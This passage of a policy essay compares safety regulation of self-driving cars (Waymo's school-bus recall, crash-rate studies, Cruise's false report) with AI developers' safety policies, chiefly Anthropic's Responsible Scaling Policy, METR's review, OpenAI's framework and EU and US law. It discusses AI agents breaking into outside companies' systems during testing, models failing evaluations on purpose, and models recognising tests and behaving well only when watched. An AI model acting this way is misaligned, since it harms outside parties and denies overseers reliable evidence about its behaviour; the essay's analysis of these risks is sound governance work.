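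The EU's approval process also tests some things locally. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, lane-keeping and collision avoidance are tested on a track, but the response to national traffic rules is tested on public roads.

Suppose human drivers in a new city have three injury crashes per million miles, and the operator's automated cars have had 0.6 per million miles in its old cities. If the system were no better than the human drivers in the new city, the chance of it driving a million miles without an injury crash would be e^−3, or about 5%. A million miles without one would therefore be fairly good evidence that the system was better. A hundred cars driving 150 miles a day would take 67 days to cover that distance. But even if the old rate held in the new city, the chance of a million miles without an injury crash would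 be only e^−0.6, or 55%, so a single crash would not prove that the system had failed to adapt.

Evidence on serious injuries takes far longer to gather. If humans cause 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, the operator would need 15 million miles without one, which would take the same hundred cars almost three years. Authorities therefore have to rely partly on evidence from elsewhere when they let a service grow, and expanding gradually gives them time to notice if they were wrong.

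Conditions can also change in a city where the system has driven extensively. When a large power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers were delayed, and some cars stood still in traffic. Repeated tests of a single car at a dark junction might not have revealed this problem.

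### The school bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may cross the road. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. By late November, the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars.

In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received new software by 17 November. But cars in Austin kept passing buses. The NTSB reported that in one case in January 2026, a remote worker responding to a query from the car wrongly said that the bus's signals were not active.

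The problem was mainly a gap in Waymo's system that the company carried from city to city, not a failure to adapt to local law, since the basic duty is much the same across the country. Austin found so many cases partly because its buses have cameras that record passing vehicles. A city with the same cars but no bus cameras might have concluded that there was no problem, so the evidence an operator brings from an earlier city is only as good as that city's means of detecting mistakes.

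A fixed test would be useful here because the hazard is familiar and the correct response is clear. Before letting a company drive near schools, a state could test whether its cars stop for a stopped bus when they approach from several directions and in different light. Regulators should also repeat the test and check the camera footage after a recall, because in this case cars still failed to stop for buses after the company reported that it had updated every car.

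### Waymo's crash rate and the human comparison

None of the bus incidents in Austin is known to have injured a child, so they hardly affected Waymo's crash statistics, which are very good. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, studied 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They counted Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and estimated the crash rate of human drivers from police reports and mileage in the same areas, matching the types of road and vehicle. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, air bags or suspected serious injuries than human drivers did. Its injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

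Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims instead, which do not depend on whether the police wrote a report. In 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers would be expected to have about 78 and 26, so the reductions were 88% and 92%. Compared only with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

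Both studies have Waymo authors, but the crash reports are public and other researchers can check much of the work. A bigger problem is that the studies compare Waymo's system with average drivers, who are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, while the British act and the UN rules refer to careful and competent drivers. An earlier Waymo study used a comparison closer to that standard in simulations of a small set of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. A model of an alert driver who always watched the road avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's system avoided 75%. This result is encouraging, but the advantage is much smaller than the comparisons with average drivers suggest, and it depends on the simulation.

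Estimating the death rate takes even more data. Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the research organisation RAND, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and has grown quickly since. But a combined total covers several cities and many versions of the software, so it would be weak evidence about safety in a snowy city that contributed only 1% of the miles.

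### Whether authorities can judge a safety case

Regulators usually know less than the firms they oversee, and the newest driving systems widen that gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN group in October 2026 that some of these systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan also said that investigators may struggle to reproduce a decision or find the cause of an accident. An engineer can't easily divide such a system into parts and argue that each one is safe.

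The rules also need work. Britain found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provisions for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road-safety group want clearer rules for returning control to a human, including a check that the person is physically able to operate the controls. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so it seems wise to settle the rules for returning control before manufacturers start relying on their own assumptions.

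Mutual recognition adds to the difficulty, because a manufacturer can choose where to apply. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for an authority's competence applied to countries that only accept approvals granted elsewhere. Britain replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. This spares small countries from hiring AI experts, but it also means one weak authority could let a dangerous system into many markets.

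Supporters of safety cases can reply that, besides reading the document, the authority can audit the company, run its own tests and compare the argument with what happens on the road. It may also be able to detect unsafe driving before crashes happen. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in which the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. Researchers would still have to check that such measures work for software, which may follow closely without the slow reactions that make this dangerous for a human.

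Approval by safety case depends on the company telling the truth. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later admitted that it had sent NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging. Regulators need raw data from the vehicles and serious penalties for hiding it, and Britain's criminal offences serve this purpose better than voluntary guidance.

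### Training for the test

Fixed tests are easier to judge, but manufacturers can design for them too narrowly. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by insurers, began testing crashes that hit only the outer front corner of the driver's side. In 2016, it tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for the driver's side, and only one earned that rating again. Volkswagen went further and programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it.

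A driving system can learn a known scenario in the same way, without anyone intending to cheat. If engineers adjust the software until it passes a test with a child running from behind a white van, it may have learned to react to the white van rather than the child. The EU's law deals with this partly by varying the test parameters, and authorities can also keep some scenarios secret. But varied tests are harder to repeat exactly, and a manufacturer that fails one may complain that another company got an easier version.

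Manufacturers have spent decades designing cars to protect crash-test dummies, and this has saved lives because a dummy in a laboratory crash is similar enough to a human body in a real one. No small set of driving tests resembles traffic that closely. According to EUR-Lex, EU law therefore supplements its tests with the manufacturer's evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk over its lifetime. This combination makes sense, provided that a good safety case cannot excuse a failed test. A company whose car drives past a stopped school bus should have to fix it, however safe the rest of its driving is.

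## AI developers' own safety policies: from fixed thresholds to risk reports

A company that wants to sell a self-driving car in the European Union has to convince an authority that the car is safe. Developers of frontier AI, by contrast, have mostly written their own safety standards and judged their own compliance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). Anthropic's policy is especially useful to study because the company publishes each version with a list of changes, so outsiders can follow its move from fixed thresholds towards a process standard.

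### The if-then design

Anthropic called its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. Scaling means training models with more and more computing power, and the policy made each further step conditional on safety. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. The company names a capability threshold, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a dangerous weapon, and tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic must not go further until stricter safeguards are in place.

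Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The models of 2023 needed ASL-2. More dangerous models would need ASL-3, which was meant to stop users from getting help with weapons and to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what much more capable models would require.

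Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months, with a buffer so that the tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of the threshold. It set this buffer at a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the RSP, thinks Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to misuse without a policy like it, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. This is plausible, but it is an insider's judgement, and there is no similar company without a policy to compare Anthropic with. Anthropic notes that some competitors built classifiers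 against biological weapons, but they may have been following its example or responding to the same danger.

### The first rules to go

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and changed some test tasks without updating the policy. It had also not designed one set of tests around the sixfold buffer, because it could not reliably predict what a larger model would be able to do. The fourth lapse was potentially more serious. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Such tests can make a dangerous model look safe, though Anthropic believed the risk of this was low.

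Version 2.0 of the policy, published at the same time, dropped many of the details. The interval between full assessments grew to as much as six months. Staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. The ASL-3 requirements described what the safeguards had to achieve and left the methods open. Anthropic replaced fixed rules with process and result standards but kept its promise to stop.

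In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic made a change that was harder to defend. It no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, such as technically skilled employees. It argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few dishonest employees would not add much to it. That may be right, but because Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it came into force, it could expect people to suspect that it couldn't meet the original one.

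### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this language. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps Version 3.0's structure.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
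|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | Stop, unless competitors are going ahead without similar safeguards | No general duty to stop; promises to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Security that could stop state-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds, but never fully defined | A recommendation for the whole industry |
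| Plans for better safeguards | Set by the next safety level | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
| Published assessment of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months |
| Outside review | Outside experts contribute to assessments | Required for some reports |

The two remaining promises to delay are narrow. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, in which case it will match those safeguards. These are also the situations in which a delay would disadvantage Anthropic least.

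One goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap was to build an automated system that could find ways around the company's biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders who compete for rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough to check in principle, though Anthropic ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

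A risk report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For each danger, it must set out the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and another senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the report is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve.

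Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete text. They can't block a model, but Anthropic asks them to publish their views within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable.

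### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models began passing most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a test of knowledge does not show that a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that a more capable model is available by the time they finish. A company in this position can add safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did, but it will struggle to persuade governments and competitors that they must act too.

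Karnofsky says the promise to stop also distorted Anthropic's thinking. If the company declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it might have to pause for years, because nobody knew how to meet the requirements. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Staff were therefore under great pressure to conclude that the model was below the threshold. Karnofsky does not think their conclusions were unreasonable, but says he felt the pressure. He also thinks that distant, impossible targets made it hard to plan, while ambitious but achievable ones had got people to work on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's restrictions.

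The other reason was that a company that pauses alone might let less careful developers take the lead. The old policy tried to address this with an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", while the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. So the promise was always conditional, though Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and did not correct people who believed this.

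### The critics' case

Critics respond that a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping requires a large sacrifice. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and the company removed the promise before reaching them. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitment in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos. Those sacrifices are evidence of good intentions, but the if-then policy was supposed to reassure people who could not rely on the company's intentions.

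Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that competitors will copy the weaker promise without copying the risk reports. They also say that if companies can't solve the problem alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They still came to view the change more favourably than they had at first, because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred that it be honest about this rather than make a promise it would not keep.

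I find this only partly convincing as a defence of the new policy, so it helps to separate two things that version 3.0 changed together. A standard's form is how closely it specifies what to do. Whether it binds depends on what happens to someone who doesn't do it. Any combination is possible:

| | Content fixed in advance | Content left open |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | England's ban on combustible cladding | Britain's offshore safety case |
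| Not binding | The US table of beef cooking times since HACCP | Anthropic's roadmap goals |

The ambiguity of the thresholds is a good reason for replacing them with risk reports, because a reasoned assessment is better than a score if no test can show whether a model has reached a threshold. But an oil company's safety case is also a reasoned assessment, and the company still cannot operate the platform until the regulator, HSE, accepts the safety case. Ambiguity doesn't explain why Anthropic should be free to go ahead after a bad assessment.

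The pressure on staff is a reason to change who decides. Britain dealt with the same pressure in oil companies by giving the decision to a regulator. Anthropic instead reduced the pressure by removing the consequence attached to the decision, which should make its reports more candid but also makes them less able to stop anything.

Only the argument about competitors directly supports a weaker promise. It is serious, but it would apply just as well to a policy with perfectly clear thresholds, and the old escape clause already addressed it. The main advantage of the new version is that the exception is no longer in a footnote.

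### A threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy to a threshold that had been central to the argument. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably caused a "dramatic acceleration" in progress.

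Dramatic acceleration means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if that happens in one year. Doubling the pace of progress is much more demanding than doubling each researcher's output, because twice as much work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

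Anthropic has repeatedly revised the definition of this threshold. In July 2026, it clarified that the threshold requires the overall pace of progress to rise. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools doubled it back to that rate, the threshold would not be met, even though AI would account for half of the progress. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of a self-reinforcing process.

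Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of mid-July and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version of the report and much other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models' catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. In the example above, that would be a 76-fold improvement instead of an 81-fold one, a difference too small for any measurement of AI progress to detect. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold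 by July.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR also made its own estimate. Its best guess for October was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but the public can't see most of the reasoning behind this figure because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what drove the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help other companies go faster. Both reasons are probably sincere, but both favor withholding the reasoning, so it matters that METR could at least say publicly that redactions had affected its report.

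On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the filing based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because benchmarks show how fast research was going when the company built the models, so a company that waits for them may learn of an acceleration too late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier draft of the filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. However, outsiders haven't seen the forecast, so they can't check it.

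Under the old policy, a model that reached the equivalent threshold would have needed security that Anthropic did not know how to achieve, and the company might have had to pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, to pursue ambitious security research, and to assess its models' behaviour more systematically. It isn't clear whether outside review of its reports is now compulsory, because that rule applies when a model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had said a day earlier that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't.

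Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work and raised the standards it must meet before training starts. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. The delay supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without having committed itself in advance. However, Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and nothing in the policy would have required it to delay at all.

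### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for a model's capabilities. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development.

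Two companies can use the same policy design but set very different thresholds. For self-improvement, one test for OpenAI's Critical level is whether AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. If AI made a laboratory three times as fast, it would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. The baselines differ somewhat, but not by enough to close that gap. OpenAI's policy, like Anthropic's, also had an escape clause, under which OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

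In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked an outside company's computer systems. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, without a person approving each one. Anthropic's models had also broken into outsiders' systems. According to thezvi, Calvin complained that Anthropic had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests.

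A threshold that triggers safeguards before release is badly suited to this kind of accident, because the harm can happen while the developer is still testing what the model can do. Uber's fatal crash in Arizona also happened during testing. Misconfiguration may well be part of the explanation, but a company that tests dangerous abilities has to expect some mistakes in its own set-up and make sure they don't affect anyone outside the company.

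OpenAI revised its safety rules in August in response to the attack. In September, it proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before starting a frontier training run. Amodei's proposals for legislation are similar. Mathur reports that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and wants regulators to have the power to stop them.

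Requiring the safety case before training solves the problem of timing but weakens the evidence, because there is no model to test yet. The developer has to predict the model's abilities from earlier models, and Anthropic found in 2024 that it could not do this with confidence. A sensible safety case would therefore depend less on prediction and more on containment. It could show that the model will have no route to outside systems during training, that staff can detect and stop the model if it finds one, and that the company will pause at set points to test what it has built. An outsider could check most of this in advance. If the developer approves its own safety case, though, the requirement adds little to what a careful company would already do.

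### An argument that a model can't do something

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Goemans and colleagues (2024) published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways someone could use the model to cause serious harm, chooses test tasks to represent them, decides how to run the tests and reports the results.

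Suppose that a developer claims that its model would not enable a person with little technical skill to carry out a damaging attack. The case might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| We know the main ways an unskilled attacker could use the model | Interviews with security experts and records of past attacks | The model makes a new kind of attack possible |
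| Anyone who could do these things could also do our test tasks | Experts compare the tasks with real attacks | Some real attacks are easier than the tasks |
| We got the model's best performance | Testers gave it tools, time and several attempts | Attackers find better tools or try more often |
| The model failed the tasks | Scores and transcripts | The model failed on purpose, or the scoring was faulty |
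| The result will still apply after release | The developer will repeat the tests after updates | Users combine the model with software that didn't exist at the time |

The argument is sound only if all five steps are correct. If the developer were 90% confident in each step, and the steps were independent, it could be only about 59% confident in the whole argument (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If a step failed, the model might still be safe, but the developer would not have shown that it was.

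The number of attempts can matter a lot. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, testers who give it ten attempts have an 18% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰). An attacker who makes 200 attempts and can tell when one has worked has a 98% chance. This is why it mattered that some of Anthropic's early tests didn't allow for several attempts.

An inability argument also stops working once a model can do the task. The developer then has to argue that safeguards will stop people from misusing the model, or that the model itself will not misbehave. Anthropic has largely reached this point. Its August report makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. Only the first, that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, is about inability. The others mostly concern the models' tendencies and Anthropic's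 ability to limit the damage. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but can't count as independent.

### When a model recognises a test

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as a company with an invented name or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people and 0.5 for guessing. Developers have since released much more capable models.

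A model that recognises a test might still behave as it otherwise would. But if some models would behave better when they think someone is watching, a good result is much weaker evidence of how a model behaves the rest of the time.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model would sabotage its developer's work, given the opportunity. You run a set of tests that would expose such a model 95% of the time if it couldn't recognise them. It passes, and the chance that it is a saboteur falls to about 0.6%. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a saboteur would recognise the tests and behave well throughout. The tests would then expose it only 19% of the time, and after a pass the chance that it is a saboteur is still 8.3%. In general, if p is the initial probability, d the chance that the tests expose an unsuspecting saboteur and r the chance that it recognises them and hides, the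 probability after a pass is

p[1 − d(1 − r)] / [1 − pd(1 − r)].

More tests of the same kind would barely help, because a model that has recognised one will probably recognise the next. Reducing r would help more, for example by building tests from real work. Developers can also monitor what models do in ordinary use, or examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is treating a situation as a test. Neither method is fully reliable, because ordinary use rarely offers an opportunity for serious sabotage and researchers still understand only part of what happens inside a model. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

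The opposite mistake is also dangerous. A model that has seen thousands of artificial scenarios might assume a real system is artificial too and attack it.

An AI model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in each, so its test results may not transfer even within a single product. A hospital that gets a disappointing result from a sepsis model can look for differences in its patients or records, whereas test recognition could affect every test an AI developer has.

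### Safety cases or risk reports

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine AI safety cases from the perspective of safety assurance, the engineering field that developed safety cases for industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. They argue that AI researchers who borrow from this field have used its methods in a limited way. They want to keep safety cases but give them better foundations, and they rework existing sketches of arguments about deceptive models and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

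An inability argument usually starts with a model and one dangerous ability, so it covers much less than an offshore oil safety case, which addresses every major hazard on one platform. A general-purpose model has no single setting for a safety case to describe, and its developer may not know who will use it, what software they will connect to it or what they will rely on it for. Someone who builds a medical service on the model cannot learn much about its safety in that service from an argument that it can't help with cyberattacks.

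Karnofsky makes a different objection, similar to the Nimrod inquiry's reason for preferring "risk cases". Someone writing a safety case knows the conclusion before starting, whereas someone writing a risk report has to describe the risk, whatever it turns out to be. Anthropic's policy requires the company to acknowledge when it considers a model's risk significant, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. HSE would be unlikely to accept a safety case in which an oil company made a similar admission.

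Risk reports are therefore better than fixed thresholds for finding out what a developer thinks, but worse for deciding whether it should go ahead, because no conclusion, however bad, counts as failing. Williams and Freund suspect that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would get much less attention than a pause. A company could also publish a vague report and still comply with a similar policy. Karnofsky accepts this and hopes that public comparison with better reports will embarrass such companies into improving.

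Anthropic has not entirely abandoned safety cases. It still recommends that the whole industry make "strong arguments" for safety at each threshold, and says third parties should decide which arguments are good enough. The disagreement is mostly about who should have to meet this standard before there are third parties to judge the arguments. Until then, a candid report checked by an outsider with full access is probably more useful, as METR did for one part of Anthropic's report. METR could say that it disagreed about the threshold, but Anthropic decided how to respond.

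## Frontier AI law in the European Union and the United States

The European Union and several American states have given public authorities some power over frontier developers, which outside reviewers such as METR lack. Their laws rely mostly on process standards, which require a developer to write down how it will manage the most serious risks, follow that document and report serious incidents. Scholars disagree about how long AI law should stay this flexible, and some campaigners don't trust companies with so much discretion.

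### Why AI might need flexible rules

*Leashes, not guardrails*, by Coglianese and Crum, takes the account of process standards that Coglianese and Lazer developed for industries such as food and applies it to AI. AI includes software that looks for tumours, drives cars, sorts job applications and writes code. Harm may come from the data, the model's design or training, or the hardware, and the product can change every time the developer retrains it. A single design rule or test would therefore suit very few AI products.

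Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as an input. A model can still learn to discriminate through postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban might make this harder for the developer to notice. They would instead require firms to manage their own risks and keep people watching the AI through training, testing and use. They compare this approach to a leash, which allows some freedom but works only if somebody holds it, whereas a guardrail is a fixed barrier. They make an exception for AI with a narrow, well-defined task. A car's AI-assisted brakes, for example, should still pass the ordinary braking test.

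Variety is a strong argument for process standards in AI as a whole but a weaker one in frontier AI. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and they use broadly similar methods, which counts in favour of fixed rules by Coglianese and Lazer's criteria. The better reasons for a process standard for frontier AI are that the models change quickly and that nobody can yet measure the risk of a catastrophe well.

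### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently hire people able to do this monitoring. The requirements would become more specific as good practices emerged.

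Some requirements could be specific from the start, such as a list of the information that developers must report. Others should stay general for now. Methods of preventing misuse change quickly, for example, so a standards body might require a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks and let developers decide how to reach it. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new model, so their proposal combines principles with a process standard.

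They base this on seven assumptions and accept that firmer rules might be better if any of them is wrong.

| Assumption | Why it favours starting with principles |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly | Requirements must adapt, and officials need discretion |
| Many safety practices are still new | Nobody knows which practices to require |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Principles give them a reason to look for better methods |
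| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Developers need close oversight, though this could also favour rules |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Developers should do the work of finding good practices |
| Regulators can judge a practice more easily than they can prescribe one | They can review developers' plans before they are able to write detailed rules |
| Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | These companies are large enough to handle a vague duty |

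Anthropic's trouble with its ambiguous thresholds and the break-ins during testing in 2026 both support the assumption about risks.

AI safety practices are becoming more established. Most leading developers now have written policies, tests for dangerous abilities and plans for handling incidents, so a legislature could require at least these basics. A rule defining a safe test score would be harder to write, because researchers still disagree about how to interpret the scores.

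Good ideas have also come from outside the companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies. But outsiders often can't do technical work on safeguards without access to the models.

The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge what developers do. The EU has struggled to produce detailed standards, as described below, which supports the claim that prescribing practices is hard. But judging plans can be hard too: England's new building regulator took over six months to decide many applications. AI regulators have had little practice at this, since neither the EU nor the American states require a company to have a safety case accepted by an authority before it releases a model.

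Large developers can cope with uncertainty, but they can also afford to contest a vague duty in court for years. Schuett and colleagues do not count this as a drawback of their approach.

### The case for firm rules now

With a firm rule, a company knows its obligations before it spends money on training a model. The rule is also easier for a regulator with few staff to enforce, because checking a date or a number takes much less expertise than judging whether a company was careful enough.

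Distrust of the companies is another reason for fixed rules. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders in November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they argued that the most demanding duties in EU law depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Hungary had proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI laboratories. Both ideas could work with a process standard, but compliance with a fixed rule would be much easier to check.

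Nakanune.ru's *ЕС призвал заключить глобальное соглашение по ИИ* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a pause of 60 to 90 days after training so that developers can check a new model's safety, as well as independent audits. The pause would be a fairly firm rule, because an inspector could verify it from the company's logs and the company could not argue that 20 days had been enough. But it would not guarantee useful testing, so it would work only together with requirements about what to do in that time.

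Even a firm prohibition can require judgement. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the company behind a general image generator breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes, and if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. An inspector still has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate, although the law firm thinks a company would struggle to show this if it relied only on its terms of use.

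### One duty written in three ways

A legislature could require developers to test whether new models have dangerous cyber abilities, such as being able to break into a hospital's network. It could write this duty as a principle, a process standard or a fixed rule.

| Form | Possible wording | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A developer must adequately test each frontier model for dangerous cyber ability before release. | Whether the tests were good enough, which takes an expert and probably a comparison with other developers |
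| Process standard | A developer must list the ways someone could use the model for cyberattacks, choose tests for each, set in advance the result that will trigger stronger safeguards, repeat the tests after significant updates and keep records. | Whether every listed threat has a test, whether the developer set the trigger before seeing the results, and whether it repeated the tests after updates |
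| Fixed rule | Before release, a developer must run the regulator's 200 test tasks, with the listed tools and ten attempts at each task, and send the regulator the full logs. | Whether the developer ran every task as required and whether the logs support the reported score |

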